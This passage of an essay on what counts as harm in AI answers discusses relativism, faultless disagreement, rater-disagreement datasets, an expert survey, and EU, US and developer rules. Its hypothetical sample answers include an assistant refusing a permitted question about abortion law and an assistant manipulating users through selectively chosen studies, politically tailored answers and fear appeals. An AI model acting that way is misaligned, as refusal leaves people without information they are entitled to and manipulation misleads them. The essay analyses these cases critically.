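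Another reply is to question whose standards count. The official claims to speak for his society, but the citizen who typed the question evidently wanted to know. If harm depends on the standpoint of the person affected, the refusal may harm her whatever the official thinks. He also can't easily show that other citizens share his outlook, because he has prevented them from discussing it. This is the most effective reply, but it works only if someone dissents. If a whole population sincerely prefers not to know, the relativist has to accept that the refusal harms nobody by local standards. A realist can still say that they are all mistaken, but that gives him no new argument to convince them.

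### Disagreement without fault

Perhaps two people can disagree about harm without either being wrong. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel defines such a case as one person judging that something is so, another judging that it is not, and neither making a mistake. He takes most of his examples from matters of taste, where he thinks the idea is most plausible.

One argument against faultless disagreement, in which neither person is mistaken, is that one of them must have a false belief. The wrong date either harmed the user or didn't, so someone is wrong about whether it did, and that looks like a mistake. Wright reports that most theorists have come to reject faultless disagreement as incoherent, whereas relativists often present it as a success for their view, because they can say that each belief is true relative to the person who holds it.

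*Faultless Moral Disagreement* defends another way for realists to accept the idea, which is to treat a fault as a failure of reasoning. Two experienced radiologists may read an ambiguous scan with equal care and reach opposite conclusions. One of them is wrong, even though neither reasoned badly. Disagreements about the wrong date are plausibly like this, since a hedonist and someone who thinks knowledge is good in itself may have read the same books and considered the same examples. A developer that sees disagreement this way has no reason to discard a minority's judgements as careless, but it doesn't have to conclude that everybody is right.

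The comparison with taste is less helpful for making policy. People who disagree about rhubarb can order different puddings, but if a developer decides that explaining abortion law is harmful, nobody who uses its assistant gets the explanation.

### Agreement for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls described how people with different religions and philosophies can support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. For example, a Catholic may oppose false medical advice because life is sacred, and a hedonist because illness hurts. They can support the same rule against it without agreeing on why the rule is good or whether relativism is true.

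The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics of relativism go further and claim that any culture must endorse a core of values to flourish. Rawls's proposal does not depend on this claim, but it does require more than a truce. People who accept a rule only because they lack the votes to change it will drop it when they win an election, and a rule about political bias in AI is especially vulnerable to this.

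A consensus can also cover too few harms. In 1970 it could hardly have included a rule about sexual harassment, since people had no term for it. People may also agree on a rule only because its wording is vague. Nearly everyone will support a ban on answers that cause "significant harm", but they will disagree when they have to decide which answers it covers.

### Doing without the word

The philosopher Ben Bradley thinks we should stop using the concept of harm in moral theory. He says it should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Rabenberg reports that Bradley set seven tests for a theory of harm. For example, a good theory should match our judgements about cases, explain what all harms have in common, and avoid assuming that harming is wrong. Bradley argues that every existing theory fails badly. He calls the concept "a Frankensteinian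 jumble" and suspects that moral disapproval distorts our judgements about harm.

Johansson and Risberg answer that the failure of the existing theories doesn't show that the concept is a jumble. If Bradley is right about the distortion, that helps someone who wants a theory, because she can discount the judgements that conflict with it. It also doesn't matter that people can be harmed in many different ways. People commit murder by poison and by pushing victims out of aeroplanes, and the concept of murder is useful because it captures what these acts have in common. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) examines a wider range of sceptical arguments and also finds none of them convincing.

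Even if Bradley is wrong about moral theory, his proposal is worth trying on AI answers. Without the word "harm", a critic of the one-sided safety summary would have to say what happened. The summary raised the user's credence that the supplement was safe to 0.8, when the evidence supported 0.3. It left out studies that the assistant could have found. It also made the user more likely to take something dangerous to her liver. The developer could check each of these statements, and might accept all of them while still denying that it had harmed anyone. Norcross's position suggests a similar replacement. *Some Acts Really Harm*, which opposes his view, explains that he regards only comparative facts as fundamental. We could say how much better or worse off an answer left someone than each alternative would have, without also saying whether it harmed them.

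Such descriptions would improve incident reports and research papers. In *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, Tahzib also proposes dispensing with harm, and cites Joseph Raz's observation that the concept takes its specific meaning from the moral theory it belongs to. Two people who both call an answer harmful may therefore be making different complaints, and a plain description would reveal this. But a developer can't decide from a description alone whether to change the answer. The developer also needs a threshold, such as how large a rise in unsupported confidence is too large, and whoever sets that threshold is making the decision that the word "harmful" used to express.

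In *Against Epistemic Harm*, Meluvor (2025) offers a more limited version of Bradley's proposal. He would keep the general concept of harm but drop Fricker's primary epistemic harm. People could still complain about the wrong and any damage that followed.

### Counting the people who object

Developers mostly decide what is harmful by asking people to rate answers. For years they usually collected a few ratings of each answer and kept the majority verdict. In 2023 researchers at Google, led by Lora Aroyo, released the DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) dataset to show the disagreement this discards. It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters in the United States and India gave each of 990 conversations about 60 to 70 ratings, and more than a hundred Americans rated each of another 350. The dataset records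 the raters' backgrounds and the full distribution of their verdicts.

The number of raters matters. Suppose 100 people rate an answer, and 20 of them belong to a religious minority. Of those 20, 16 call the answer harmful, as do 24 of the other 80. The majority verdict is that the answer is acceptable, since 40% of all raters object, but 80% of the minority disagree with that verdict. If the developer instead chose three raters at random, a majority of them would call the answer harmful about 35% of the time (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³), and the developer could not tell a real difference between groups from chance.

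Later studies confirm that people differ in what they judge harmful. Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected 27,375 ratings of model responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. *PluriHarms* (2026) had 100 people judge 150 prompts chosen to range from harmless to harmful and from agreed upon to disputed. The raters judged prompts involving imminent risks and tangible harms to be more harmful, and their education and own experience of toxic content helped explain why they disagreed.

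Neither study shows which group a developer should follow. A developer could block whatever a majority dislikes, or whatever any sizeable group dislikes, and in the invented example these rules give opposite results. Protecting every group from what it dislikes also means refusing more questions, which leaves the people who asked them without answers.

Ratings are a poor guide to several of the sample answers. A rater who doesn't know the missing studies has no reason to object to the one-sided safety summary, and a rater who sees just one of the minimum-wage answers won't notice the tailoring. A vote shows what people *think* is harmful, which is closer to evidence about fairness and trust. It doesn't show whether anyone was left worse off, which is what matters on the welfare view.

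### What the experts ranked

Saeri and colleagues surveyed specialists using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and may then revise their answers. This can remove disagreements that come from misunderstood definitions while leaving the real ones visible. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030.

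"False or misleading information" ranked fifth, with an average severity of 3.44 out of 5 if companies and governments take no further measures, just below the top three risks at 3.49. The difference was larger for catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing harm on that scale, compared with 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. Deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality were separate categories, and more than a fifth of the experts named each among their three greatest concerns.

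These percentages are averages of people's beliefs, not measured frequencies. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Also, 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

The definition of the risk covers only information that systems generate or spread inadvertently. Like the two-stage definition in *Unmitigated?*, it counts inaccurate beliefs and lost autonomy as well as the harm that can follow when people act on them. It therefore includes the accuracy view, part of the manipulation view and the welfare view. But the severity scale had ten areas of harm, including injury, financial loss, unequal treatment, civil rights and damage to democratic norms, and none of them was simply being wrong about something. An expert who thought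 that a false belief was bad in itself had nowhere to record that, and the wrong date would score as negligible even though it fits the definition.

The experts agreed most at the ends of the scales. When they judged a group or organisation "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, they reached the study's standard of consensus 81% of the time, compared with 14% for "moderately vulnerable". This is roughly what we would expect if people agreed on clear cases and disagreed about the rest, although the end of a scale also includes everyone who would have chosen a more extreme rating if there had been one.

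They also judged that users and the wider public were the most vulnerable, but that developers of general-purpose AI and governments bore most of the responsibility for acting. Saeri and colleagues point out that competition discourages developers from being cautious and tempts them to press governments for weaker rules, so developers and governments could fail together.

### What the authorities chose

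The European Union's ban on manipulative AI, in Article 5 of the AI Act, combines the manipulation view with the welfare view. The technique must be subliminal, manipulative or deceptive, and must impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover lawful persuasion. Their treatment of techniques that help people stop smoking suggests that a hidden technique can also fall outside the ban if its result is good.

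European data-protection authorities rely more on the accuracy view. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, the Swedish authority recommends confidence thresholds and human review to reduce false output, and a report for the European Data Protection Board proposes checking the intermediate steps of an AI agent's work as well as its result. The paper objects that accuracy usually means agreement with answers that somebody chose in advance. Checking against those answers would also miss what the paper calls a consensus illusion, an answer that presents one narrow perspective as though everyone shared it.

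In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order thus combines the view that answers should be accurate with the view that they should treat opposing sides fairly. But it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and people who support those policies will not consider that neutral. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the principles into their contracts. The Federal Trade Commission's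 proposal of July 2026 on secretly steered models would apply to companies that sell to the public.

Developers' own rules are broader, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires proof that anyone was left worse off. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model from steering users towards an agenda, including through psychological manipulation, selective emphasis or refusal to discuss controversial topics. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models forbids creating false impressions through technically true statements and allows appeals to emotion only if they are accurate and relevant. It also treats an unhelpful answer as a drawback, not a safe default.

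The table applies the wording of these rules to the sample answers. A court or a company might read some of them differently.

| Sample answer | EU ban on manipulation | US order on federal purchases | OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong date | Outside the ban | Fails on truth-seeking | An error, but not deception |
| The one-sided safety summary | Banned only if the selection was manipulative or deceptive and serious illness was likely | Fails if it hides a conflict in the evidence | Against the rules if the assistant chose the studies to reassure her |
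| The frightened patient | Probably allowed, because the vaccine benefits her | Probably outside the order | Against the rules, unless the fear is accurate and relevant |
| The refused question | Outside the ban | Not clearly covered | Against the rules without a good reason |
| The two minimum-wage answers | Probably allowed, because significant harm is hard to show | Probably fails on truth-seeking, but fails on neutrality only if the developer intended the slant | Against the rules |

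The companies' rules are the broadest, but the companies also interpret them, and a user who thinks an assistant has broken them can do little except complain or leave. European regulators can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the ban, but only in the few cases that meet both of the ban's conditions. An American agency can cancel a contract, but that doesn't directly help members of the public. The woman who wanted to know how abortion law differs between states has the least protection, because whether she gets an answer depends almost entirely on a policy the developer wrote and can change.
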